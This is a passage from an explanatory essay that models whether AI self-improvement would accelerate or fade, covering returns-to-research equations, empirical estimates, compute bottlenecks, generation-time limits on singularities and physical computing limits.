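The rule also gives a very different answer when applied to the level of AI capability instead of its age. Sandberg and colleagues note that, if we know only that growth has not reached a ceiling, a similar argument puts the best guess for that ceiling at twice the present level. That allows one more doubling, which would take about four months at the recent pace. The rule gives another seven years of growth when applied to time, enough for more than 19 doublings and a roughly 760,000-fold increase in time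 horizons.

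## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it die out?

A trend's age and size are poor guides to how long it will last, so a better forecast needs to explain what drives the growth. In an intelligence explosion, the driver would be self-improvement, which differs from copying. When bacteria divide, their offspring divide no faster than they did, so the population's percentage growth rate stays the same. A self-improving system uses its output to raise its growth rate. If an AI finds a way to run on half the computing power, the same machines can run twice as many AI researchers, and the next discovery may come sooner.

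The next discovery may also come later if it is harder to make. The returns parameter r in dA/dt = kA^r determines which effect is stronger, because each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling always takes one year.

| r | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total | Twenty doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1 month | 3.9 years | 4.1 years |
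| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 3.5 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| 0.5 | 23 years | 75 years | 2,470 years |

When r is below 1, self-improvement never stops in the equation, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. People often describe this as self-improvement "fizzling" or dying out. With r = 0.8, the quantity ends up growing as the fifth power of time.

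AI can advance very quickly for a while even if r is below 1, although the acceleration can't sustain itself. Suppose that handing research over to AI makes progress ten times as fast overnight, and that r is 0.8 from then on. Ten doublings then take two years, compared with 5.8 years at r = 1.2 without the jump. Progress returns to its original pace only after about six years, when the quantity has grown 100,000-fold.

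### Where r comes from

Economists already had an equation for research that gets harder over time. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ equals 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and is lower if they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If the number of researchers is fixed and β is positive, the exponent on A is below 1 and growth fades. Jones explained steady growth by the continuing rise in the number of researchers.

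AI could supply the researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* goes through the algebra for a world in which AI systems do all the research. If A is the efficiency of AI software and C is the amount of computing power (compute) devoted to research, the AI workforce is L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λA^(1−β) = δC^λA^(1+λ−β).

With compute held fixed this is the original growth equation, with

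r = 1 + λ − β.

So r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, which raises research output by 62%, but it also makes each further percentage gain 41% harder. Overall, progress becomes 15% faster, and r is 1.2. If β is 0.9 instead, each further gain becomes 87% harder, so progress slows by 13% and r is 0.8. Machines in this second case can design better machines, but no explosion follows, contrary to Good's claim that one "unquestionably" would.

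In this model, AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats it as a rough lower bound, since an AI could also choose to work on its intelligence. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for Epoch AI, are less sure whether accounting for intelligence would raise or lower the estimate. They note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would achieve little, so intelligence could matter more than numbers. But intelligence has probably grown more slowly than efficiency, and using it as the measure of progress would lower r.

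### Flat or FOOM

Yudkowsky argued in December 2008 that a self-improvement loop would rarely produce moderate growth. He thought human technology had improved steadily because the brains improving it stayed roughly the same, whereas an AI that redesigns itself changes the system doing the improving. In his view, either each improvement leads to too little further improvement and the process quickly dies out, or it goes FOOM. Steady growth would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, a narrow target he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

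Jones's equation supports part of this. When the number of human researchers grows exponentially, technology settles into exponential growth at λ/β times the researchers' growth rate, whatever the values of λ and β. Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of compute, only r = 1 gives exponential growth. Economists call this a knife edge, because even the slightest change in r eventually produces a different kind of curve.

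When r is close to 1, the difference between speeding up and dying out can take a long time to show. If the first doubling takes one year, ten doublings take 11.7 years at r = 0.95 and 8.6 years at r = 1.05. Either would look much like ordinary exponential growth to the people living through it.

The argument also depends on compute staying fixed. If compute grows exponentially at rate g and λ is smaller than β, efficiency settles into exponential growth at the rate

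gλ/(β − λ).

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, efficiency grows at three times the rate of compute for as long as compute keeps growing. Since r is 0.8, the loop would fade on its own, but the outside supply of compute keeps it going. This doesn't require fine tuning, because growth in compute sustains growth in efficiency for any r below 1 as long as λ is positive. The middle path is therefore narrow for an AI confined to the machines it already has, the case Yudkowsky mostly had in mind, and fairly wide for an industry that keeps buying chips.

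Nor does r have to stay constant. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe how a loop can produce a "growth spurt". Suppose training an AI requires two processes whose computing costs add up, so that

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂,

and AI can improve only the second. If the two start out equally efficient, even infinite progress on the second merely doubles overall efficiency. A spurt like this would accelerate at first and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the first process.

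In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated the problem as "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its thinking to develop better algorithms or faster computers, which increase its capacity to think, and the question is how large the increase is each time. He proposed that people on each side of the debate write down their return curves and say which curves the historical record rules out.

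Part of his evidence was human evolution. Over several million years, our ancestors' brains grew to three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Natural selection did not become more effective in that time, so if each improvement had been far harder than the last, progress should have nearly stopped. This is some evidence against very steep diminishing returns, at least up to the human level, but it is only indirect evidence about software. Selection for intelligence may also have strengthened as human social life became more complicated.

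### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the best-known case against the growth that an intelligence explosion would require. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he begins by arguing that the burden of proof is on the hypothesis's defenders. They claim that machine intelligence will keep accelerating until it is far beyond ours, and he thinks they have offered too little evidence for such a strong claim.

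His first specific objection is that good ideas become harder to find. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that keeping up the steady doubling of transistors per chip took more than 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

But the chip industry doesn't support Thorstad's argument well. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than twenty times. By the rule for steady growth, λ/β was therefore around 5, and a self-improving loop needs only 1. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, progress would have accelerated enormously. The 5 is generous, because Bloom and his co-authors counted all research spending, including equipment, and a loop that adds only workers would make less progress with each doubling. Even so, self-improvement dies out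 only if research gets harder faster than the workforce grows, so showing that research gets harder isn't enough.

Thorstad's second objection is that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI does nine-tenths of a research project instantly but people do the rest at their old pace, the project finishes only ten times faster. The usual reply is that the human share could shrink, and at a hundredth the project would finish a hundred times faster. Tom Davidson and three other economists, in a 2026 working paper on innovation networks, found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle lead to explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. Chan, Winter and colleagues discuss this result in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) and admit that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

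He also argues that exponential growth in hardware has brought only roughly linear gains in what computers can do. Whether gains look linear depends on the scale, as it did with benchmark scores and time horizons. A linear gain in a chess rating, for instance, is an exponential gain in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The loop depends on AI producing more research, which test scores measure only roughly.

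Thorstad's objections seem strongest against the sustained acceleration he set out to criticise. They do much less to rule out a tenfold speed-up that lasts until a hard-to-automate human task limits progress.

### Estimates of r

Researchers have tried to use the history of software to measure returns. Most report the ratio λ/β, which they also call r. This ratio differs from the exponent r, but the two pass 1 together, so we can use either to tell whether a loop would accelerate.

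Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made some of the first estimates in 2024, ranging from about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish to about 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence in 2025 and concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research.

Ho and Whitfill then looked at computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort, and compared it with how quickly software in each field had become more efficient. Their central estimates of λ/β ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models had the highest estimate, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, which both include values below 1, where the loop fades.

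Counting papers misses a lot of relevant work. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a design feature of modern language models that owes much to earlier research on computer vision. So they also measured effort inside one company, OpenAI. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022 and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model software roughly tripled each year. Weighting compute at two-thirds, the share of research money they think goes to it, gives a λ/β of about 0.96. This estimate leaves out ideas that OpenAI took from elsewhere. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's staff and compute, so including it would raise the estimate.

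Rapid growth in compute over the period also makes the returns harder to estimate. Some apparent software progress may have been possible only because compute was growing, in which case the returns with fixed compute are lower than they appear. But most estimates cover only the main training run and ignore improvements made after it, which would raise the returns.

Chan and colleagues worked out what these numbers would mean if AI did all the research. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the exponent r is 1.39. Each doubling of training efficiency would then take 76% as long as the last. They start from evidence that software improvements alone double efficiency about every 4.5 months, so progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

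A λ of 1.40 is strange, though, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Jones introduced λ to allow for wasted effort and took it to be at most 1. The ratio of λ to β can be estimated much better than either number alone from data on a period of steady growth. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, β is 0.72 and r is 1.28. The tenfold speed-up then takes 23 months instead of 17, so the broad conclusion still holds.

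It is harder to know whether the equation applies to a software explosion. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, and a software explosion would multiply that effort by orders of magnitude. The equation also puts no limit on how much work can happen in parallel. As Ho and Whitfill point out, it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of software progress almost immediately, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

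### Does scarce compute block the loop?

AI research uses compute both to run AI researchers and to test their ideas. There seems to be plenty of compute for running them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. If expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's, this is enough for 20 million AI researchers (with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million).

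Those researchers would have to share the computers they need for experiments. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not go into a released product, and 10% went to final training runs.

Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter. Suppose research effort is

K^(2/3) · L^(1/3),

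where K is compute for experiments and L is AI labour. If K is fixed, only a third of the growth in labour turns into research effort. All of their estimates of λ/β shrink by a factor of three, which takes every one of them below 1. With the average values of λ and β, r falls from 1.39 to 0.46. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, ten doublings take about 18 months at the higher value and 35 years at the lower one.

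Even this formula may be too kind to the explosion, because enough extra labour can still make up for any shortage of compute. Economists often use a more general one,

effort = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is negative, the two inputs are complements, and neither can fully replace the other. As labour becomes unlimited, the first term disappears and effort approaches a maximum of K/2^(1/ρ). If both inputs equal 1 today, that maximum is a 32-fold increase when ρ is −0.2, but only a doubling when ρ is −1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a ρ of −0.2 as an example, in which an unlimited supply of godlike AIs would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold.

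A thirtyfold speed-up still means a year of research every 12 days. Suppose it happened at once, compute never grew again, and β is about 1. The first five doublings of efficiency would take less than five months. Progress would then slow because research effort was no longer growing, and the next five doublings would take more than twelve years. Someone living through the first few months would probably call them an explosion, even though the loop would be well below the threshold for sustaining itself.

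No one has measured ρ well. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025, using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute at AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The answer depends on what counts as an experiment. If researchers can learn what they need from small tests, better software reduces the compute those tests need, which loosens the constraint. If each test has to be nearly as large as the latest training run, the available data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Researchers already predict the performance of large systems from small ones, but they do not know how far they can extend the method.

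There is also some evidence that software progress depends on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms had improved faster for very large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as far as the available compute can exploit them. Automated researchers might then discover better methods that nobody had the machines to use. But Cunningham and colleagues add that companies may have found methods suited to large machines because they were building large machines.

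Both sides usually hold compute fixed to see what software could do alone. In practice, better AI earns money that buys more chips. In a working paper, Davidson and his co-authors combine this economic loop with the software loop and find that the outcome depends on their joint strength. Even if each loop would fade alone, the two together can accelerate. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so this route would be slower than one through software, at least at first.

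Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI systems can generate their own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. This approach also suits much of AI research, but it is far less promising in biology, where checking an idea may take months of lab work.

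### Is the loop already accelerating?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made the most explicit attempt to compare today's AI with the threshold. They ask whether AI capabilities could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or training compute, and they measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

Their reasoning has three steps:

1. Raising the index by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency.
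2. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so about 15% more effort buys that 15%.
3. Each new point must therefore make AI researchers at least 15% more productive, or it will not pay for the next one.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point, compounded. According to the paper, the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but seem to be getting stronger.

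The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, or only 2% to 4% a point. But Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency now improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If effort still only triples, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the same fourfold gain would exceed it.

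Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent change. If, hypothetically, productivity went from twice to four times the original level over the last four points alone, each of those points would have added 19%. A loop could therefore cross the threshold while its average stayed well below it.

In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration very loose and a first draft. They described several ways in which an acceleration might die out, found no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and concluded that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also accept that AI has not yet reached the threshold, but they expect the gap to keep narrowing.

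AI companies report that AI does a rapidly growing share of their coding and research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people wrote code by hand in 2023, then got short snippets from chatbots, and now use agents that write whole files. AI now writes over 80% of the code that Anthropic approves, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. Claude did 1% of the company's research and development work with only broad human supervision in March 2026 and 26% by August, although Anthropic's own models made these ratings. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

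These measure how much of the work AI does, and progress need not rise in proportion. If writing code were 40% of the work and AI made it instantaneous, research would go only 1.7 times as fast. This may explain why Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress despite the fourfold gains its staff describe. METR's October estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is close to twofold, though its range extends well above that. But a faster pace alone doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because AI companies have also been buying chips and hiring staff.

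In September 2026, Ramez Naam questioned whether an intelligence explosion was happening. He read OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat, although OpenAI's later figures show success rates doubling. His criticism that benchmark tasks are too tidy is better supported, since AI systems still do worse on work that requires judgement.

Cunningham and colleagues model uneven progress of this kind. They distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Self-improvement requires only the narrow abilities, so AI could become much better at programming and mathematics while its usefulness elsewhere grew at an ordinary pace. They think this is more likely in the near future than a general acceleration, though a narrow system might also discover a way of learning that worked in every domain.

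Better data would narrow the range of possibilities considerably. To estimate the strength of the self-improvement loop, outsiders need to know how AI companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public figures for spending on running these systems.

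## Does an explosion need growth without limit?

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, if a self-improvement loop is strong enough to keep speeding up (r above 1), A always becomes infinite at a finite date. The S-curve objection's best argument that a FOOM needs endless growth relies on this result. If every accelerating loop leads to infinity, and nothing physical can become infinite, then perhaps no physical loop can accelerate.

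That would not follow even if this were the only equation available, because a quantity can follow a hyperbola for a long way before something stops it. And the philosopher Toby Ord found in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the link between acceleration and infinity comes mostly from the choice of equation.

### When a curve reaches infinity

Suppose growth depends on the current level in some other way, so that dA/dt = f(A), where f is always positive. At level A, gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the time needed to pass every finite level:

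t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

If the integral converges, meaning that its value is finite, A becomes infinite at time t*. Otherwise, A stays finite at all times. Ord calls convergence the blow-up condition.

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, reaching level A takes 1 − 1/A units of time. This time is always less than 1 but approaches 1 as A grows, so A becomes infinite at t = 1. If f(A) = A log A and A starts at e, reaching level A takes log(log A) units of time. This time increases extremely slowly as A grows, but it has no upper limit, so A never becomes infinite in finite time.

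The roboticist Hans Moravec found this boundary while experimenting with models of computers that do their own research. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he found that growth was exponential if computing speed was proportional to accumulated knowledge, but reached infinity in finite time if speed was proportional to the square of knowledge. He had expected the cases in between not to reach infinity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he showed that a growth rate equal to any power of A even slightly above 1 does, whereas a rate of A(1 + log A) does not.

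The table compares four such growth laws. Each quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at the same rate. Times are in years.

| dA/dt | Thousandfold | Millionfold | 10¹⁰⁰-fold | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exponential) | 6.9 | 13.8 | 230 | Never |
| A^1.01 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 90 | 100 |
| A(1 + log A) | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.4 | Never |
| A² | 0.999 | 0.999999 | Just under 1 | 1 |

The second law reaches infinity in a finite time, but its first millionfold increase is hard to tell from exponential growth. The third never becomes infinite, but within six years it passes 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so staying finite doesn't make a curve physically possible. Whether a curve ever reaches infinity is therefore a poor guide to how fast it climbs through the levels that matter to people.

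Kurzweil preferred the growth law A log A because it never becomes infinite. In a 2003 exchange with Moravec, quoted by Ord, Kurzweil found it hard to explain how anyone could get infinite knowledge "from a finite world". He accepted the S-curve objection's premise that the world is finite and still expected growth to accelerate.

A growth rate of A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one benefits slightly from the others' work, so that individual output rises with the logarithm of their number. Ord thinks a loop would rarely follow this law or a close relative, because even a mild tendency for ideas to get harder to find would change the law. The range of laws between exponential and singular growth is narrow in smooth equations, but becomes much wider once the model includes the time a loop takes.

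### Loops take time

An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start on the next one. The equations above omit this delay, because in them each tiny gain immediately speeds up the next.

Ord compares the loop to a microphone placed too close to a loudspeaker. The sound has to travel from the speaker to the microphone before the system can amplify it again, so if they were 30 metres apart, the volume would rise in steps of about a tenth of a second. Those steps are short enough to ignore, but the steps in AI development can take months or years.

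If Aₙ is the capability after n trips round the loop, the version with steps is

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ).

If f(A) = A² again and each trip takes one year, a quantity that starts at 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. From there the number of digits roughly doubles every year. The quantity still never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of trips fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Under the smooth version of the same law, it becomes infinite after one year.

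If growth happens in steps, reaching infinity in a finite time requires infinitely many trips, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero. It also has to shrink fast enough that the total time stays finite. If the first trip takes a year and each later trip takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take two years. If the nth trip takes 1/n years, the trips also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. The first 12,367 take ten years, and the total grows without limit as more are added.

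*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* turns this into a theorem. A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps.
- Aₙ eventually passes every finite level as n increases.

A loop that fails one condition has no singularity, however easily it meets the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then a number with 620 digits, all in just over two years. But the loop fails the Zeno condition, so it has no singularity. In the other example, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. After four trips and about two years, A has increased by 2.08, but this loop has a singularity roughly a century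 after it starts.

These examples show how sharp the dividing line is, but they also show a weakness in the classification. Anyone living through the two processes would call the first an explosion and might not notice the second. Ord accepts that his categories depend on what happens as A goes to infinity, which never happens in a real process, and says only that he hopes the categories are still useful for real processes. He points out that computer scientists get a lot of use from theories about machines with unlimited memory, though no such machine exists.

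Generation time, the length of one trip around the loop, is easy to confuse with doubling time, the time A takes to double. A loop that doubles A in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples A in two seconds, but half the generation time. If every trip took a month, and successive trips multiplied A by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time would fall from a month to a half, a quarter and then an eighth of a month. Growth would be super-exponential, with the doubling time approaching zero, but there could be no singularity because each trip would still take a month.

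AI companies release small improvements all the time rather than in neat generations, and many loops overlap. Ord also considers a smooth model in which today's progress depends on the capability that existed some fixed time ago. The delay prevents a singularity in that model too.

Since these delays are unlikely to fall to zero, Ord concludes that super-exponential growth without a singularity "is the default". On this account, an intelligence explosion does not require the infinity that sceptics object to.

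### Solomonoff's doublings

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, published one of the earliest models of such a loop. Ray Solomonoff had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field. In his model, c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and equivalent machines, with the human community equal to 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, and yearly spending on machines is R. Then

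dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac.

The first equation means that money buys artificial researchers, and the second means that researchers make computing cheaper. Solomonoff chose the constant a so that human researchers alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. Once there were as many artificial researchers as human ones, the cost would halve every two years.

The combined equation contains c², and c becomes infinite for any positive R. An R of 1 is enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price, and c then becomes infinite after about four and a half years. It takes 11 years if R is a tenth as large, and a little over 21 if R is a hundredth as large.

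Solomonoff did not believe the infinity, and wrote that such values usually show that the equations are breaking down. He also admitted that the progress depended on undiscovered computing technologies. He still thought it very likely that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He compared the effect to having a century's discoveries, including relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and computers, all arrive in one year.

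*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses a simpler version, in which each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than 0.1 years, or about five weeks. The first five doublings take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 years as before, and each later one takes 0.1. Growth no longer becomes infinite in year 4, but ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, still take only 4.4 years, and twenty take 5.4. The table gives the results for other minimum doubling times.

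| Shortest possible doubling | Thousandfold | Millionfold | Billionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | Just under 4 years | Just under 4 years | Just under 4 years |
| 0.1 years | 4.4 years | 5.4 years | 6.4 years |
| 0.5 years | 7 years | 12 years | 17 years |
| 1 year | 11 years | 21 years | 31 years |
| 2 years (no acceleration) | 20 years | 40 years | 60 years |

The floor of 0.1 years delays the thousandfold increase by less than five months, so most of the explosion remains. With a floor of one year, growth never becomes more than twice as fast as it was at the start, and few people would call that an explosion.

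The length of the floor therefore matters much more than its existence. For Solomonoff's case, five weeks looks far too short, because his loop includes building new hardware, and a chip factory takes years to build. Ord gives different generation times for different parts of AI research. Developing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades, and designing a better way to train a large model takes months. Rewriting the software around an existing model can take seconds, but he expects such quick loops to soon stop producing gains if nothing else about the AI changes. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

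### An explosion that ends in a plateau

If generation times can shrink only so far, and each trip round the loop improves AI by about the same percentage, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to have four phases:

1. Human researchers drive progress, and capability grows exponentially at today's kind of pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so the growth rate rises. Growth in this phase is super-exponential.
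3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

In the example with a floor of 0.1 years, the second phase would last a little under four years. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, the third phase would last about a year and a half. The last two phases together form an ordinary logistic curve, so someone who predicted in the first phase that AI progress would follow a sigmoid would eventually be right, but an explosion would still have happened.

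This order of events isn't guaranteed. A ceiling only 20 times the starting level would stop growth during the second phase, before AI research reached full machine speed. If each trip added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth in the third phase would be linear. Ord also warns against assuming that an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, since it might run out of suitable data or exhaust one type of hardware much earlier.

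Trouble doesn't even require acceleration. If AI capability would have followed A(t) with human researchers alone, and AI made the research ten times faster throughout, capability would follow A(10t), the same curve with the time axis compressed. A logistic curve that would have taken 30 years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of its ceiling would take three.

Ord considers even a speed-up of this kind dangerous. A decade of progress would arrive every year, and safety research, company decisions and public understanding might not speed up to match. The leading company's advantage would also grow, because a rival three months behind would lag by what used to be two and a half years of progress. That makes it more likely that one company would dominate the others. Ord offers the factor of ten as an illustration, not a forecast, and slow experiments or scarce computing power could keep the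 real figure well below it.

Whether faster progress along the same curve counts as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad requires accelerated growth that leads to a discontinuity in human history, so a constant tenfold speed-up would probably not qualify. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) require only that human-level AI lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than the whole of humanity. A compressed S-curve would meet that definition if its ceiling were high enough.

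### What an infinite value means

Economists have often rejected growth models that produce an infinity. Sandberg describes two economists who required in advance that knowledge not become infinite at any future date, nor start from zero at any past date. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is knowledge, r above 1 violates the first requirement and r below 1 violates the second. Only r = 1 satisfies both, so they concluded that knowledge must grow exponentially.

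Sandberg thought it unreasonable to demand that a simplified model hold for all time. The exponential meets that demand only because it stays finite at every date, and it still gives absurd results within a few thousand years, as Bartlett calculated for human population. Von Foerster's hyperbola doesn't meet it, because it reaches infinity at a finite date, but it fitted two thousand years of population estimates well.

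In physics, an infinite value usually marks the point where an equation no longer applies. Sandberg quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who wrote that singularities do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". For example, a coin spinning down on a table wobbles faster and faster as it sinks, and in an idealised model the rate of wobbling becomes infinite at the moment the coin lies flat. A real coin stops just before that, but its wobbling still speeds up enough for people to hear the pitch rise.

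The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford used this idea for the opposite purpose in 1998, in a discussion of the writer Vernor Vinge's predictions about superhuman intelligence. He argued that a "simple resistive term" can always remove a singularity, because nothing works perfectly and breakdowns would interrupt any group that tried to race ahead. Nielsen (1998), in *Singularity*, a reply posted to a mailing list, questioned this argument because a superintelligence might find ways around the obstacles and an interruption might be only temporary.

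The mathematics also requires more than Benford suggested. Subtracting a small resistance proportional to A from the law dA/dt = A² changes little:

dA/dt = A² − 0.01A

still reaches infinity from a start at 1. The resistance has to grow faster than the growth it opposes. Subtracting A³/1,000,000 instead does work, and the quantity levels off at a million. Benford was right that some such term always exists in practice, but a term that removes the infinity may still leave a millionfold increase.

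Some quantities can even become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. Suppose a system makes ten mistakes in every 100 hours of work, and its designers eliminate one of the ten each year. The mean time between failures is 10 hours at the start, 20 hours after five years and 100 hours after nine. After ten years the system makes no mistakes, and the figure is infinite. These values lie exactly on the hyperbola with r = 2, although the designers remove mistakes at a constant rate. The last few mistakes are usually the hardest to remove, so most real systems never reach zero, but reaching it would not violate any law of physics.

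Ord compares this to a discovery about black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from inside which light cannot escape. Decades later, physicists showed that this infinity came from his choice of coordinates and that nothing becomes infinite there.

METR's time horizon resembles a mean time between failures. If it became infinite, AI systems would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks METR uses, however long. They might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and a later system might do the same work with far less computing power. Ord also doubts that a rising time horizon would by itself make generation times collapse, because it measures the length of tasks an AI can complete rather than how fast it works. A forecast that time horizons will soon become infinite is therefore only weak evidence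 for an intelligence explosion. The impossibility of infinite energy doesn't count against that forecast.

Switching to a logarithmic scale does not remove an infinity, because the logarithm of an infinite quantity is also infinite. But it can turn super-exponential growth into polynomial growth. If A grows as e^(t²), for example, its logarithm grows only as t².

### What the objection rules out

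The S-curve objection refutes a literal singularity in any quantity that needs matter, energy or a minimum time per step to grow, but hardly anyone defends one. The only possible exception Sandberg found was the physicist Frank Tipler, who proposed that a collapsing universe could reach a state of infinite information at its end. Astronomers now have good evidence that the universe's expansion is accelerating, so a collapse looks unlikely.

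The objection is also a good reason not to treat the date when a hyperbola reaches infinity as the date of a real event. Rising growth rates don't imply a coming singularity either. In one of Ord's examples, a measure of intelligence grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. The measure never reaches infinity, although it grows about 310-fold in the first year. Ord thinks that, without strong assumptions about how the pattern continues, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

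To rule out an explosion, and not just infinite growth, a sceptic needs evidence that some limit is tight. Either of two limits would be enough in the simplified version of Solomonoff's model, though neither follows from the universe being finite. One is a minimum doubling time of one year. The other is a ceiling at eight times the starting level, which would stop growth after three doublings, or three and a half years.

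## How far off are the physical limits?

Physicists have calculated the most computation possible with a joule of energy, a kilogram of matter or a region of space, so we can count how many doublings remain before each limit.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and puts out one, which is 1 only if both inputs were 1. If the output is 0, nobody can tell from it which of three possible pairs of inputs went in. The laws that govern individual particles never lose information in this way, so the missing information must end up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The smallest possible amount of heat per erased bit is

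kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

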